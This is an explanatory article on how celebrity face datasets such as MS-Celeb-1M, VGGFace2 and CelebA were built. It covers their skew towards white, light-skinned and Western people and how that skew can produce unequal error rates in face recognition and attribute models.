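# Western bias in celebrity face datasets and its effect on face recognition and attribute models

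## What are celebrity face datasets, and what are they used for?

A celebrity face dataset is a collection of face photographs that researchers gathered by searching the web for the names of famous people. The largest contains about 260 million faces. Each photograph is labeled with the person's name or a code for it, and some datasets also label properties such as age, gender or a smile. These datasets are the usual public training data for face recognition models, which identify the person in an image. They are also used to train attribute models, which predict properties like those above.

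Most people in celebrity face datasets are light-skinned, and most are famous in Europe or North America. Models trained on these datasets are used on everyone's faces, and many make more mistakes on some groups of people than on others. Researchers disagree about how much of that difference comes from the photographs. "Western" here describes people famous in Europe and North America and the look of their published pictures. It does not mean white or light-skinned, although most studies measure skin colour and ancestry.

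### How a model compares faces

Face recognition covers two tasks. In verification, the model decides whether two images show the same person, as a phone does when it compares its owner's stored face with the face of whoever is holding it. In identification, the model searches a gallery of known people for the best match to a single image.

Both tasks depend on the embedding, a list of numbers (often 512) that the model produces for each face, so that two pictures of the same person give lists that are close together. A similarity score measures how close they are. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) uses a common one, the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which runs from −1 to 1. Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system declares a match. At any threshold, the system can make two kinds of error. The false match rate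 is the share of different-person pairs that it wrongly declares a match, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it wrongly declares different people.

The operator of a face recognition model can reduce false matches without changing the model by raising the match threshold, but this increases false non-matches. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a widely used test, has 3,000 same-person pairs and 3,000 different-person pairs. In an invented example, a model is tested on LFW with a threshold of 0.4. If 15 of the different-person pairs score above the threshold, the false match rate is 15/3,000, or 0.5%. If 60 of the same-person pairs score below it, the false non-match rate is 2%. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.5, perhaps only 3 different-person pairs still score above it, a rate of 0.1%, but 150 same-person pairs now score below it, a rate of 5%.

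Operators usually decide what false match rate they can tolerate and set the threshold to achieve it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests commercial systems, reports its visa and border results at one false match per million different-person pairs. According to Dai and colleagues, a search through a large gallery may need a rate of one in a hundred million or lower. At one in a million, searching a gallery of a million strangers produces about one false match per search. LFW is too small to measure such rates because it has only 3,000 different-person pairs, so a single false match gives a rate of one in 3,000.

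An attribute model takes one face and assigns a property to it, such as male, young, smiling or wearing glasses. It can also learn from the data used to train recognition models. In *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) first trained a network to tell about 8,000 celebrities apart, then trained it on attribute labels. When they left out the first stage, average accuracy over 40 attributes fell from 87% to 83%. In learning to distinguish people, a network seems to learn a good deal about their gender and the shape of their features.

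### Why celebrities

Training a recognition model takes many people and several different photographs of each, because of the training method described in *Partial FC* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2020). The model is trained as a classifier with one class per person, and each class has a centre, a list of numbers of the same length as an embedding. Every training photograph pulls its own person's centre towards it and pushes the other centres away, with the strongest push on those the model is most likely to confuse with the right one. Developers then discard the centres and keep the part of the network that produces embeddings. The finished system can therefore be used on people who were not in the training set, so a few hundred photographs of an actor help it to tell two strangers apart at an airport.

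Older collections lacked this kind of variety. They were small sets of photographs that researchers took of volunteers under controlled conditions. FERET, one of the better known, has 14,126 images of 1,199 people, according to *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (Huang, Mattar and colleagues, 2008). Large companies have used far larger sets. Facebook trained a model on 500 million images of 10 million people, and Google trained one on 200 million images of 8 million people, but neither company shared its images. Police forces also hold many labelled face images but cannot publish them.

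University researchers needed faces that somebody else had already photographed and named. Yi, Lei and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Face Representation from Scratch*, called it "nearly an impossible mission" to collect random faces from the internet and then identify them. Celebrities are easier to identify because fan pages, news sites and film databases print their names beside their pictures. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *MS-Celeb-1M*, gave two further reasons for using celebrities. Recognising famous people is useful in itself, for instance in captioning news photographs, and researchers have a good chance of finding several reliable images of popular figures that can be distributed under a licence.

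### From a list of names to a set of faces

VGGFace2, a dataset from the University of Oxford, shows most clearly how celebrity face datasets are built, because Cao, Shen and colleagues (2017) published counts for every stage in *VGGFace2*. They began with 500,000 public figures listed in Freebase, an online database of facts about people and things. For each name they downloaded 100 pictures from Google Image Search, and annotators kept the name only if about 90 or more showed the same person. This took three months and left 9,244 names, fewer than 2% of the list. Because selection depended on search results, it excluded people with few pictures online and people who shared a name with somebody equally visible.

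The team then downloaded 1,000 images for each surviving name, plus 200 for the name with "sideview" added and 200 with "very young", to include profiles and youthful faces. This gave 12.94 million images, in which a face detector, a program that finds faces and draws a box around each, found 7.31 million faces. Some of these belonged to other people, such as a celebrity's spouse or bandmates, so the team scored the faces with a classifier trained on each celebrity's top 100 search results and deleted those below 0.5. They also removed near-identical images, and annotators spent 21 days checking doubtful cases. Some celebrities were listed twice, such as the musician who appeared as both "Will I Am" and "William James Adams". The finished dataset has 3.31 million images of 9,131 people.

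Other teams used different methods. For CASIA-WebFace, Yi and colleagues took both names and pictures from IMDb, the film and television database, instead of using image search, and included only people born from 1940 onwards. Each person's main photo, which usually shows one face, served as the seed. Software compared the faces in the photo gallery with the seeds of the people tagged in each picture, and the team checked the groups by hand. For MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft Research published in 2016, Guo and colleagues ranked the people in Freebase by how often their names occur on the web and took the top million as a target list. They released about 10 million training images of the top 100,000 without cleaning them. Later researchers estimated that around half the images carried the wrong name.

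By 2021 the datasets had grown too large for people to check by hand. To build *WebFace260M*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2021) combined the million names from MS-Celeb-1M with three million from IMDb. They downloaded more pictures from Google for higher-ranked people, from 200 each for the top tenth to 25 each for the bottom 40%. They cleaned the result with a recognition model trained on MS1MV2, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M. The model turned every face into an embedding, grouped the embeddings in each person's folder and kept the largest group. The team then merged folders whose average faces were very similar, trained a new model on the remaining images and went through the original images again, making three passes in all. The cleaned dataset kept 42.5 million of the 260.9 million faces and about half of the 4 million people.

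The cleaned set is much more accurate, and the team estimated from a sample that under 10% of its labels are wrong. But a model trained on an earlier celebrity dataset was used to group the faces. If such a model groups some people's faces less reliably than others', cleaning will remove more of those people's pictures. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) raises this as an open question about the cleaned versions of MS-Celeb-1M.

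LFW, the oldest of the well-known sets, began with news photographs rather than a search for names. In *Names and Faces*, Berg, Berg and colleagues ran a face detector over about half a million of these photographs and matched the faces to the names in their captions. Only 77% of the resulting labels were right, so Huang and colleagues produced LFW as a cleaner collection. About 71% of the people in LFW have just one picture each, which makes it a poor training set. Its designers meant it chiefly as a test of whether a system can compare two people it has never seen.

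*UMDFaces* (2016) describes CelebA as the earlier CelebFaces+ collection with new annotations. A professional labelling company marked five points on every face (the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth) and answered 40 yes-or-no questions about it, giving more than eight million answers. Some of the questions are about plain matters such as eyeglasses or a hat, but others, such as "big nose" and "attractive", require a judgement, and critics have objected to several of these.

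| Dataset | Year | Source of names | Size | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 2007 | Captions of news photographs | 5,749 people, 13,233 images | Testing verification |
| CelebA | 2014 | Taken over from CelebFaces+ | 10,177 people, 202,599 images | Training and testing attribute models |
| CASIA-WebFace | 2014 | IMDb | 10,575 people, 494,414 images | Training recognition |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 2016 | Freebase, ranked by mentions on the web | About 100,000 people, 10 million images | Training recognition |
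| VGGFace2 | 2017 | Freebase, screened by annotators | 9,131 people, 3.31 million images | Training recognition |
| Glint360K | 2020 | Celeb-500K and MS1MV2 combined | 360,000 people, 17 million images | Training recognition |
| WebFace260M | 2021 | MS-Celeb-1M's name list and IMDb | 4 million people, 260 million faces; cleaned version (WebFace42M) 2.06 million people, 42.5 million faces | Training recognition |

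CelebA is also used in research on fairness. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina et al., 2022) reviewed 558 articles on fairness from 2014 to mid-2021 and found CelebA in 16 of them, which made it the seventh most used dataset of any kind.

### The withdrawal of MS-Celeb-1M

"Celebrity" was always a loose term. Microsoft's target list of a million names included many people who simply had some presence online. More than 90% of the people on the list appeared in fewer than 30 web documents, while the best known appeared in over a million.

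The researcher and artist Adam Harvey describes most of the people in the dataset as American and British actors in *Microsoft Celeb* (Harvey, 2021), but a search of the attached biographies for the word "journalist" alone found 798 people and 69,219 images. The set also included the filmmaker Laura Poitras (104 images), the security expert Bruce Schneier (107), the Saudi women's rights activist Manal al-Sharif (101) and the artist Ai Weiwei (220), none of whom had been asked. Press coverage also named the writer Shoshana Zuboff and Julie Brill, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, but Harvey lists them only among the target names, which Microsoft had distributed to invite others to collect the pictures. Adam Greenfield, a technology writer whom the Financial Times found in the data, told the paper, "I am in no sense a public person."

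The Financial Times reported on the dataset and its users in April 2019, and Microsoft took the website down within days. Microsoft said that the site was meant for academic purposes, that an employee who had since left had run it, and that the company had retired it "because the research challenge is over", according to *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*, The Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times' June follow-up. By then, research papers showed that IBM, Alibaba, Nvidia, Hitachi and Panasonic had used the dataset, as had SenseTime and Megvii, two Chinese companies that supplied equipment to officials in Xinjiang.

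MS-Celeb-1M continued to circulate after its website was taken down. In June 2019 the files reappeared on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing service for researchers. That autumn a group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned version as training material for a competition. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020), which studies what happens to the people in such datasets, used the same version to test a realistic model. According to Harvey, Microsoft's own researchers also used MS-Celeb-1M in a November 2019 paper and put a smaller version of it online.

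Peng and colleagues tried to measure how much MS-Celeb-1M was still used after Microsoft withdrew it. In a sample of one-fifth of the papers citing the dataset or its derivatives, they counted 54 uses in 2020 alone, which suggests about 270 across all such papers that year if the sample is typical. They also found 21 public code repositories offering models already trained on the data. Microsoft had allowed only non-commercial research, but just three of the 21 repeated that restriction. Peng and colleagues partly blame the continued use on Microsoft withdrawing the dataset without telling people to stop using it. They also list VGGFace2 as retracted after the same investigation.

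Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW), released in 2019, is the benchmark researchers most often use to compare error rates between racial groups. It consists of photographs from MS-Celeb-1M and sorts the people in them into four groups of about 3,000 (Caucasian, African, Asian and Indian), using scores from Megvii's commercial face analysis service.

### What researchers train on in 2026

WebFace260M has become a standard source for face recognition researchers, who usually use one of its cleaned subsets. Dai and colleagues trained their models on the full WebFace42M. *FaceMoE* (2026), a method for low-resolution images, starts from WebFace4M, a tenth of WebFace42M with 205,990 people, and its tests include LFW. *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition* (2026) used WebFace4M for every model in the study. *TransFIRA+* (2026) used images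 of 10,000 people from WebFace12M and acknowledged that they had been collected without individual consent. Glint360K is also still used indirectly. Dai and colleagues used a freely available model trained on it to search for people who appear in more than one dataset.

These datasets are not fully independent. Glint360K contains MS1MV2, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, and WebFace260M reused the MS-Celeb-1M name list, so both build on a dataset that Microsoft withdrew in 2019. Dai and colleagues used software to compare faces in MS1MV3, another cleaned version, with those in WebFace42M, and it flagged 88.6% of the 93,431 people in MS1MV3 as present in both. The true figure may be lower, because when they checked 100 such matches by hand for a different test set, only about 69% were correct. Still, a large overlap is to be expected because the names were inherited.

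Testing a model on celebrities whose faces it trained on also makes it look more accurate than it would on strangers, because a model tends to separate people it has trained on from others unusually well. When Dai and colleagues removed the flagged people from the MS1MV3 test without changing the model, its false non-match rate rose 3.6-fold at a false match rate of one in 10,000. At a false match rate of one in a million, closer to where border systems operate, it rose almost 14-fold.

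## How Western are these datasets, and where does the skew come from?

Most published estimates put white or light-skinned people at roughly 70% to 90% of the best-known celebrity datasets. Few researchers have tried to measure separately how many of the people are Western, in the sense of being famous in Europe and North America. McDuff, Ma and colleagues (2019) came closest in *Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models*. They looked up the nationalities of the people in MS-Celeb-1M and found that almost half came from the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom or Germany, which together have about 7% of the world's population.

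For race, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Racial Faces in-the-Wild*, give the fullest breakdown, using the four groups of their RFW benchmark.

| Dataset | Caucasian | African | Asian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 84.5% | 11.3% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 76.3% | 14.5% | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| VGGFace2 | 74.2% | 15.8% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| LFW | 69.9% | 14.0% | 13.2% | 2.9% |

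Asians and Indians together make up between 4% and 10% of the three training sets. Wang and Deng (2019), in *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with the 44% of the world's people who live in East Asia and India.

### CelebA and LFW

CelebA has a label for pale skin but none for race, so researchers have to estimate its composition, and they have counted different things. IBM's *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019) lists 85.8% of CelebA's faces as lighter-skinned and 14.2% as darker. It warns that the figures in its table come from different methods and that "lighter" does not mean the same thing for every dataset.

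In *InclusiveFaceNet*, Ryu, Adam and Mitchell (2018) ran a race classifier over CelebA. They had trained the classifier on web photographs of famous people, with more than 100,000 for each of four groups. It placed 75% of CelebA's training images and 69% of its test images in "Subgroup 2". Each of the other three groups had only 7% or 8% of the training images. The researchers deliberately left the groups unnamed to avoid the associations that existing labels carry. Subgroup 2 is probably white, but this is a guess.

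Khan and Mahmoud (2018) found a similar figure in *Considering Race a Problem of Transfer Learning*. They split CelebA into 140,638 images of Caucasian people and 56,375 images of everyone else, so 71% of the images were labeled Caucasian. A classifier did much of the sorting and people did the rest. On a test sample, the classifier matched the labels of two researchers 91% of the time. Doubtful cases went into the non-Caucasian set, so the 71% is probably a little low.

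In *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) labelled 3,000 random images from each dataset that had no race labels. They published the results as a chart and concluded that most of the datasets lean towards white faces, especially those built from celebrities or politicians. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of less than two percentage points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain a difference of ten points or more between estimates for the same dataset.

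Estimates of LFW's skew vary widely. Wang and colleagues put it at 69.9% Caucasian, Merler and colleagues at 81.2% lighter-skinned, and Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Without Labels*, cite an earlier estimate of 83.5% white. The gap between the lowest and highest figures is about 1,800 of LFW's 13,233 images. Some of the gap may arise because one estimate counts people and the other counts images, since a few politicians and athletes have many pictures each. The categories may also contribute. A scheme with only Caucasian, African, Asian and Indian has no obvious place for someone from Mexico or Lebanon, and researchers who put such people in different groups will get different totals.

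Estimates also conflict on the share of men and women. McDuff and colleagues say that over 75% of the people in MS-Celeb-1M are men, whereas *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* (2022) says that over three quarters are women. Guo and colleagues, who built the dataset, reported more women than men in their list of a million names. The first two figures are nearly the same with the sexes reversed, which suggests that somebody swapped the labels. McDuff and colleagues extracted nationality from the same biographies as gender, with the same software, so their figure of "almost half" from four countries is best treated as rough.

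### How researchers decide who belongs to which group

Nationality is the easiest label to check because a biography or database entry usually states it. McDuff and colleagues searched Google for a short biography of each person in MS-Celeb-1M and used language software to extract the nationality. But nationality is a poor guide to appearance. When the same team needed photographs from four groups with distinct appearances, they used United Nations population statistics to choose only countries with fairly uniform populations, such as Japan and South Korea for one group and Australia for another.

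To build RFW, Wang and colleagues identified Asians and Indians by the nationality field in Freebase. For Caucasians and Africans they used Face++, Megvii's face analysis service, and kept a person only if it placed most of that person's pictures in the same group. Under these rules, a British actor of Indian descent would not count as Indian, because Freebase lists the actor's nationality as British, but a Black British actor would count as African, because Face++ classifies people by appearance. Using a commercial face model to check the balance of data for face models is also somewhat circular. Wang and colleagues knew that Face++ had biases, and checked some of its less confident decisions by hand.

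Their table of dataset compositions gives no method for calculating the shares. If they used the same procedure there, the Asian and Indian columns would leave out most people of Asian descent who are citizens of Western countries.

Other researchers rely on human annotators. For their dataset, also called FairFace, Kärkkäinen and Joo paid three online workers to judge each face and accepted a label if at least two agreed. If all three differed, they asked three more, and if those also disagreed, they discarded the image. RFW and FairFace both exclude people who are hard to classify, which makes the groups look more distinct than they are.

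Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested whether labels like these mean the same thing across datasets. They compared four datasets that all use the categories Black, white, East Asian and South Asian, including RFW and BFW (which uses images from VGGFace2). They trained a classifier on each dataset's labels to learn how that dataset assigns race, then had all four classifiers label the same faces. The RFW classifier's predictions matched RFW's own labels on 93% of held-out faces, but matched the other three datasets' labels on only 81% on average. For the BFW classifier, the figures were 90% and 72%.

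The classifiers agreed more on some categories than on others. Khan and Fu measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when all the classifiers agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. The average was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for white. For white faces in FairFace it was only 0.44. Most studies of dataset composition put the share of white people first, so their leading figure depends on the least consistent of the four categories.

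Khan and Fu collected pictures of eight ethnic groups to see which ones the classifiers disagreed about. The classifiers agreed almost perfectly on Koreans (0.96) and Icelanders (0.94), but far less on Sardinians (0.49), Filipinos (0.47) and the Baloch of western South Asia (0.35). These scores are rough because each group had only 27 to 49 pictures, but they fit another of the study's results, that the classifiers were most likely to agree a person was white if the person was blond. In a dataset with many southern European or Latin American actors, the share of people labeled white could change a good deal with the choice of annotators.

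### Measuring skin colour instead

Some researchers prefer to label faces by skin colour rather than race because it seems more objective. Annotators may match each face to a scale, most often the Fitzpatrick scale, which a dermatologist devised to sort skin into six types by how it reacts to the sun. Or software can calculate a number called the individual typology angle from the pixel colours.

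Kärkkäinen and Joo point out that lighting changes the measured skin colour, so one person can get different values in different photographs. They also plotted the typology angle for the groups in FairFace and found that it could not separate East Asian from white faces at all. A dataset with many East Asian faces will therefore have more lighter-skinned faces than white ones.

*Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) reviewed 50 computer vision papers that labelled skin tone. Only nine described their procedure in detail, analysed how uncertain the labels were and reported how many people had each tone. Among the other 41, CelebA was the existing dataset that researchers labelled most often. Many papers also reduced the scale to "lighter" and "darker", which is how *Diversity in Faces* reports the figures for CelebA and LFW.

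Barrett and colleagues then asked 165 people in the United States to rate skin tone in portraits and in medical photographs that showed little or none of the face. The raters agreed more on the portraits, possibly because a face gave them more information. Barrett and colleagues also raise the possibility that raters were partly judging race and choosing a skin tone to match. Whether the scale ran from light to dark or from dark to light affected how sure people were of their own ratings.

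### Mostly white, mostly light-skinned or mostly Western?

These three descriptions overlap, but the evidence for each is different. Writers often treat them as one. Dong and colleagues, for instance, refer to a "non-Western population such as Black or East Asian faces", which would count Black Americans such as Denzel Washington as non-Western.

There is good evidence that most faces in these datasets are white. Classifiers, annotators and nationality records all indicate a white majority, and no plausible amount of relabelling would bring a share of 70% or 80% below half. The exact percentage is much less certain.

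The broader claim that most of the faces are light-skinned is also well supported. In CelebA, about 86% of faces are classified as lighter-skinned and 71% to 75% as white. Taken at face value, these figures mean that about 11% to 15% of the images show light-skinned people whom the classifiers did not label as white. Many of them are presumably East Asian.

While labelling CelebA, Khan and Mahmoud also noticed that its celebrities differ in race but have "similar skin-tone", and suggested that the entertainment industry's beauty standards might be the reason. They mentioned this in passing without measuring it, and make-up, studio lighting or retouching could produce the same impression. If they were right, though, counting people by race makes CelebA look more varied than it is, because its Black and South Asian celebrities would cover only part of the range of skin tones among Black and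 South Asian people generally.

There is less evidence that the datasets are mostly Western. Besides their figure for MS-Celeb-1M, McDuff and colleagues report that Americans make up 34.5% of the people in IMDB-WIKI, a collection of about 520,000 images from IMDb and Wikipedia. Both figures are for nationality, which is not quite the same as where a person is famous. An Indian film star, for example, may also be well known in London.

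Khan and Mahmoud, who worked at the University of Cambridge, asked the three participants in another part of their study how many of CelebA's celebrities they had heard of. They had heard of 85% of those in the Caucasian set and 65% of those in the non-Caucasian set. Three people are far too few to settle anything, but if the second figure is even roughly right, most of the non-white celebrities in CelebA are also famous in the West. Such a dataset could add many more Black and Asian faces and still be thoroughly Western.

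The African group makes up 14.5% of MS-Celeb-1M, not far below Africa's share of the world's population, about 17%. But if the group includes everyone a classifier identifies as Black, many of its members may be American musicians, actors and athletes, and the figure is a poor measure of how well the dataset covers people who live in Africa.

Nobody seems to have measured the other things that make a published photograph look Western, such as hairstyles, make-up, clothing, lighting and retouching. Merler and colleagues compared 23 existing face datasets, including CelebA, MS-Celeb-1M and VGGFace2, and listed none that came with measurements of facial symmetry or facial contrast, which make-up can alter. They measured both themselves, but on photographs from Flickr rather than pictures of celebrities.

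### Where the skew comes from

The source of the names seems to matter most. In the figures from Wang and colleagues, CASIA-WebFace, which took its names from IMDb, is 84.5% Caucasian. VGGFace2 and MS-Celeb-1M, which both started from Freebase, are 74.2% and 76.3% Caucasian, and LFW, which came from news photographs, is 69.9%. The figures from Merler and colleagues follow the same order, with 88% lighter-skinned faces in IMDB-Face, also built from IMDb, and 81.2% in LFW. A film and television database reflects who gets cast and whose films its users watch, while news photographs also include foreign politicians and athletes. This is only a pattern across a few datasets, which also differ in other ways.

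A larger dataset is not necessarily more balanced. MS-Celeb-1M has about eleven times as many people as VGGFace2 but a slightly higher share of Caucasians. Guo and colleagues wrote that the scale of MS-Celeb-1M guaranteed its diversity, since their list of a million names included people from more than 200 countries and "all the major races in the world". (Fabris and colleagues criticise the racial terms that follow this phrase, including "Mongoloid", as outdated.) But taking more names from the same kind of list adds people from every group without changing the proportions much.

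Ranking people by fame probably adds to the skew. Microsoft chose people for its training set by counting how often they were mentioned on the web. English is the most common language there, so the count favours people whom English speakers write about. An actor with a huge Tamil- or Indonesian-speaking audience can easily rank below a minor American one.

The language of the search may have a similar effect. Guo and colleagues searched for test images of 1,500 celebrities using their names in other languages too, where they had them, because this was more likely to find pictures of the right person. They do not mention doing so for the 100,000 people in the training set. The VGGFace2 team added English words to some of its searches, and its screening excluded people who shared a name with somebody equally visible. That would particularly affect Chinese celebrities, because names written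 with different characters often have the same spelling in the Latin alphabet. Nobody appears to have repeated such a search with names in their original scripts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Zhu and colleagues downloaded more pictures of the more famous, higher-ranked people on the WebFace260M list. As a result, the top tenth of the list accounts for about 31% of the downloaded images and the bottom 40% for about 15%. If non-Western celebrities tend to rank lower, their share of the images will be smaller than their share of the names.

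### Faces lost in cleaning

Automatic cleaning could then remove more of them. The WebFace260M team kept only the largest group of similar faces in each person's folder, and dropped the folder if that group had fewer than three faces. Somebody with 25 pictures, many of which show other people, is more likely to fail this test than somebody with 200.

Next, the team merged folders whose average faces had a similarity above 0.7, and deleted the smaller folder when the similarity was between 0.5 and 0.7. In the last of three passes, this step reduced the number of people from 2.88 million to 2.07 million. Many of the lost folders were surely duplicates, because the team had combined two overlapping lists of names. But the rule also deletes real people whom the model can't easily tell apart, and a model trained mostly on white faces may confuse people who aren't white more often.

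Measurements by Wang and Deng suggest that this could happen on a large scale. They trained a network on CASIA-WebFace and gave it pictures of 500 people from each of the four groups. For each person, they found the most similar other person in the same group and measured the angle between the two average embeddings. The mean angle was 68 degrees for Caucasians and 55 degrees for Asians, or similarity scores of about 0.38 and 0.57. The WebFace260M rule would have removed one person from a pair with a score of 0.57.

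Zhu and colleagues used a larger network, trained on many more people, and it probably separated Asian faces better than this one. But they compared millions of folders instead of 500, which gives each person far more potential lookalikes. They report how many people each stage removed but do not break the counts down by race or nationality. They also started the cleaning with a model trained on Glint360K instead of MS1MV2, and the final recognition model was almost equally accurate. That is reassuring about overall quality, but it does not show whether cleaning affects all groups alike, because both starting models were trained on celebrity datasets and the comparison used only overall accuracy.

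### What happens when researchers add Asian celebrities

Wang and Deng tested some of these explanations while trying to build better training data. They wanted one dataset with equal numbers from each group and another with roughly the same proportions as the world's population. They could find only 5,000 Asians and 2,000 Indians in MS-Celeb-1M. (RFW already had about 3,000 Indians from the same source, so they may have excluded those people first.) They then picked out more people by nationality from the full Freebase list of a million names and downloaded their pictures from Google.

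Wang and Deng's balanced dataset, BUPT-Balancedface, has about 7,000 people in each group, so they must have found at least 5,000 more Indians and 2,000 more Asians. Their larger dataset, BUPT-Globalface, has 38,000 people in roughly the proportions of the world's population. The missing celebrities were already in Freebase, and Google had enough pictures of them, but Microsoft's cut-off by fame had left them out. For these groups, at least, the skew came from a choice that a dataset's builders could reverse with some extra work.

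Zhu and colleagues' test set for WebFace260M supports the same conclusion. They asked annotators of several ethnicities to choose celebrities they knew well, rather than starting from a ranked list, and encouraged them to keep the set balanced. Of the 2,478 people chosen, 40% are Caucasian, 35% East Asian and 18% African. The East Asian share is about five times the Asian share of MS-Celeb-1M. Indians have no category of their own and are presumably among the 7% classed as "others", so a group the annotators overlooked could still be scarce.

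Changing the names does not necessarily make a dataset less Western in every respect. Wang and Deng added citizens of Asian countries, so their datasets are less Western by nationality. But as in RFW, they sorted people into groups using both nationality and Face++. If they again chose Africans by appearance, that group may still consist largely of Americans and Europeans.

The people photographed are still celebrities. Kärkkäinen and Joo note that actors may be more attractive than most people and that professionals usually take their pictures, in a limited range of situations. A publicity portrait of a star in Mumbai may have more in common with one from Los Angeles than with a snapshot of a passer-by in either city.

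To avoid this, Kärkkäinen and Joo took most of their images from Flickr, where ordinary people post pictures of each other. This removed the celebrities but not the racial skew. After labelling an initial random sample of 7,125 faces, they had to adjust how many images they took from each country, and later stopped taking any from the United States and Europe because they already had enough white faces. Part of the imbalance in celebrity datasets thus comes from the web, where people in rich Western countries have posted a disproportionate share of the photographs. Researchers who still use the older datasets inherit this imbalance. For example, *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder*, an August 2026 study of face perception, describes models trained on CelebA and three other datasets, and warns that CelebA's makers did not design it to be demographically balanced.

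## How can a skewed training set produce unequal errors?

Training adjusts a model so as to make one number, the average loss, as small as possible. The loss on an image measures how wrong the model's answer is, and the average covers every image in the training set. If the images fall into groups, the average is a weighted sum:

average loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

Here L₁ is the average loss on the first group's images, and p₁ is that group's share of the training set. Wang and colleagues count 84.5% of the images in CASIA-WebFace as Caucasian and 1.6% as Indian. A given change in the average loss on Caucasian images therefore changes the overall average about 53 times as much as the same change on Indian images.

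The weights on the groups' losses matter only when the model cannot fit every group equally well. If one setting of the model gives the lowest possible loss on both groups, it also gives the lowest weighted sum, whatever the weights are. A trade-off between groups can arise, for example, because the network is too small, because training stops early, or because a feature that helps with one group causes errors on the other.

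Competition of this kind may be weak in current networks. In *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022) trained a network with 43.6 million adjustable parameters, while CASIA-WebFace has under half a million images. A network that large may be able to fit nearly all its training images, whichever group they come from, but it can still do badly on new people from a group with few members in the training set.

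### The effect of having few examples

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe how a group's error on new data depends on the size of the training set:

group error ≈ a / (own images)^p + b / (all images)^q + c

The first term shrinks only with more data from the group itself, the second shrinks with more data from any group, and the third does not depend on the amount of data. The constants a, b and c can differ between groups.

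Rolf and colleagues fitted a version of this formula to five datasets, none of them of faces. In one, a network classified pictures by whether they showed something that travels by air or by land, and the two groups were animals (birds and horses) and vehicles (planes and cars). The second term was practically zero for both groups, so pictures of vehicles did little to reduce the errors on animals. The exponent p was close to one half. If p were the same for faces and one group had 53 times as many images as another, the smaller group would have about seven times as much error from the first term.

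Faces from different groups have much more in common than birds and planes do, so the second term probably matters more in face recognition. It mattered in some of the other datasets, such as one of book reviews. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact fitted values, because quite different values can fit the same data.

Their experiments help to separate the effects of low weight and few examples. A developer could count every Indian image 53 times, which would equalise the weights without adding any new faces. This kind of reweighting helped in the image tests, mostly when one group was very scarce, but less than a better mix of training data did. In the three tests without images, it had little effect or made the results worse. So it seems that reweighting can't fully make up for a shortage of examples.

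The average loss can hide these differences between groups. In the same tests, it hardly changed over a wide range of mixes, while the losses of the separate groups changed considerably. Even to minimize the average loss, a group that makes up 10% of a model's users should make up about 19% of its training data, under the formula above with p at one half and the same constants for both groups. This is because the first few images of a scarce group reduce the average loss more than further images of the majority do.

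### Learning to tell people apart

In face recognition the classes are people, and the loss has no term for groups. The most widely used losses add a margin, an extra distance by which the model must separate each person from everyone else. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, introduced one of the best known. They scale every embedding, and every person's centre, to the same length, so that all of them lie on the surface of a sphere and only the angles between them matter. The loss on one image is:

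loss = −log [ A / (A + B) ]

A = exp(s · cos(θ + m))

B = the sum, over every other person j, of exp(s · cos θⱼ)

In these formulas, θ is the angle between the image's embedding and the centre for the person it shows, and θⱼ is the angle between the embedding and the centre for another person, j. The margin is m, s is a scaling factor, and exp(x) means e to the power x. Deng and colleagues set m to 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, and s to 64. Training minimises the average of this loss over all the images.

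The loss is close to zero when A is much larger than B, which happens when the image is much nearer to its own person's centre than to any other person's. The margin makes a low loss harder to reach, because the formula adds 29 degrees to the angle between the image and its own person's centre.

In an invented example, an image lies 40 degrees from its own centre and 70 degrees from the nearest other centre. Without the margin, the loss would be practically zero and the image would have no further effect on training. With the margin, the loss from that one neighbour is about 0.22, so training continues to push the two people apart. If the nearest other centre were 80 degrees away, the loss would be about five millionths, even with the margin.

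So people who stand apart from everyone else in the training set contribute little to what the network learns. *Domain Balancing* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses this to explain why recognition models do badly on rare groups. It studies CosFace, a similar loss that subtracts the margin from the cosine instead of adding it to the angle. People from common groups, such as Caucasian men, have many close neighbours among the training centres, so the network has to find ever finer differences between them. People from rare groups, such as children and African women, have few close neighbours, so they satisfy the margin early and the network then learns little about what distinguishes one from another.

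The imbalance between groups is even greater in pairs of people than in individuals. If every group in CASIA-WebFace has the same number of images per person, the dataset contains about 8,900 Caucasians and 170 Indians. The network then has roughly 40 million pairs of Caucasians to separate but only 14,000 pairs of Indians, a ratio of about 2,800 to one.

Operators use the trained network on people who were not in its training set. If the network has not learned the details that distinguish Indian faces, it may give two different Indian people very similar embeddings. When this happens to many members of a group, the group's embeddings become crowded together.

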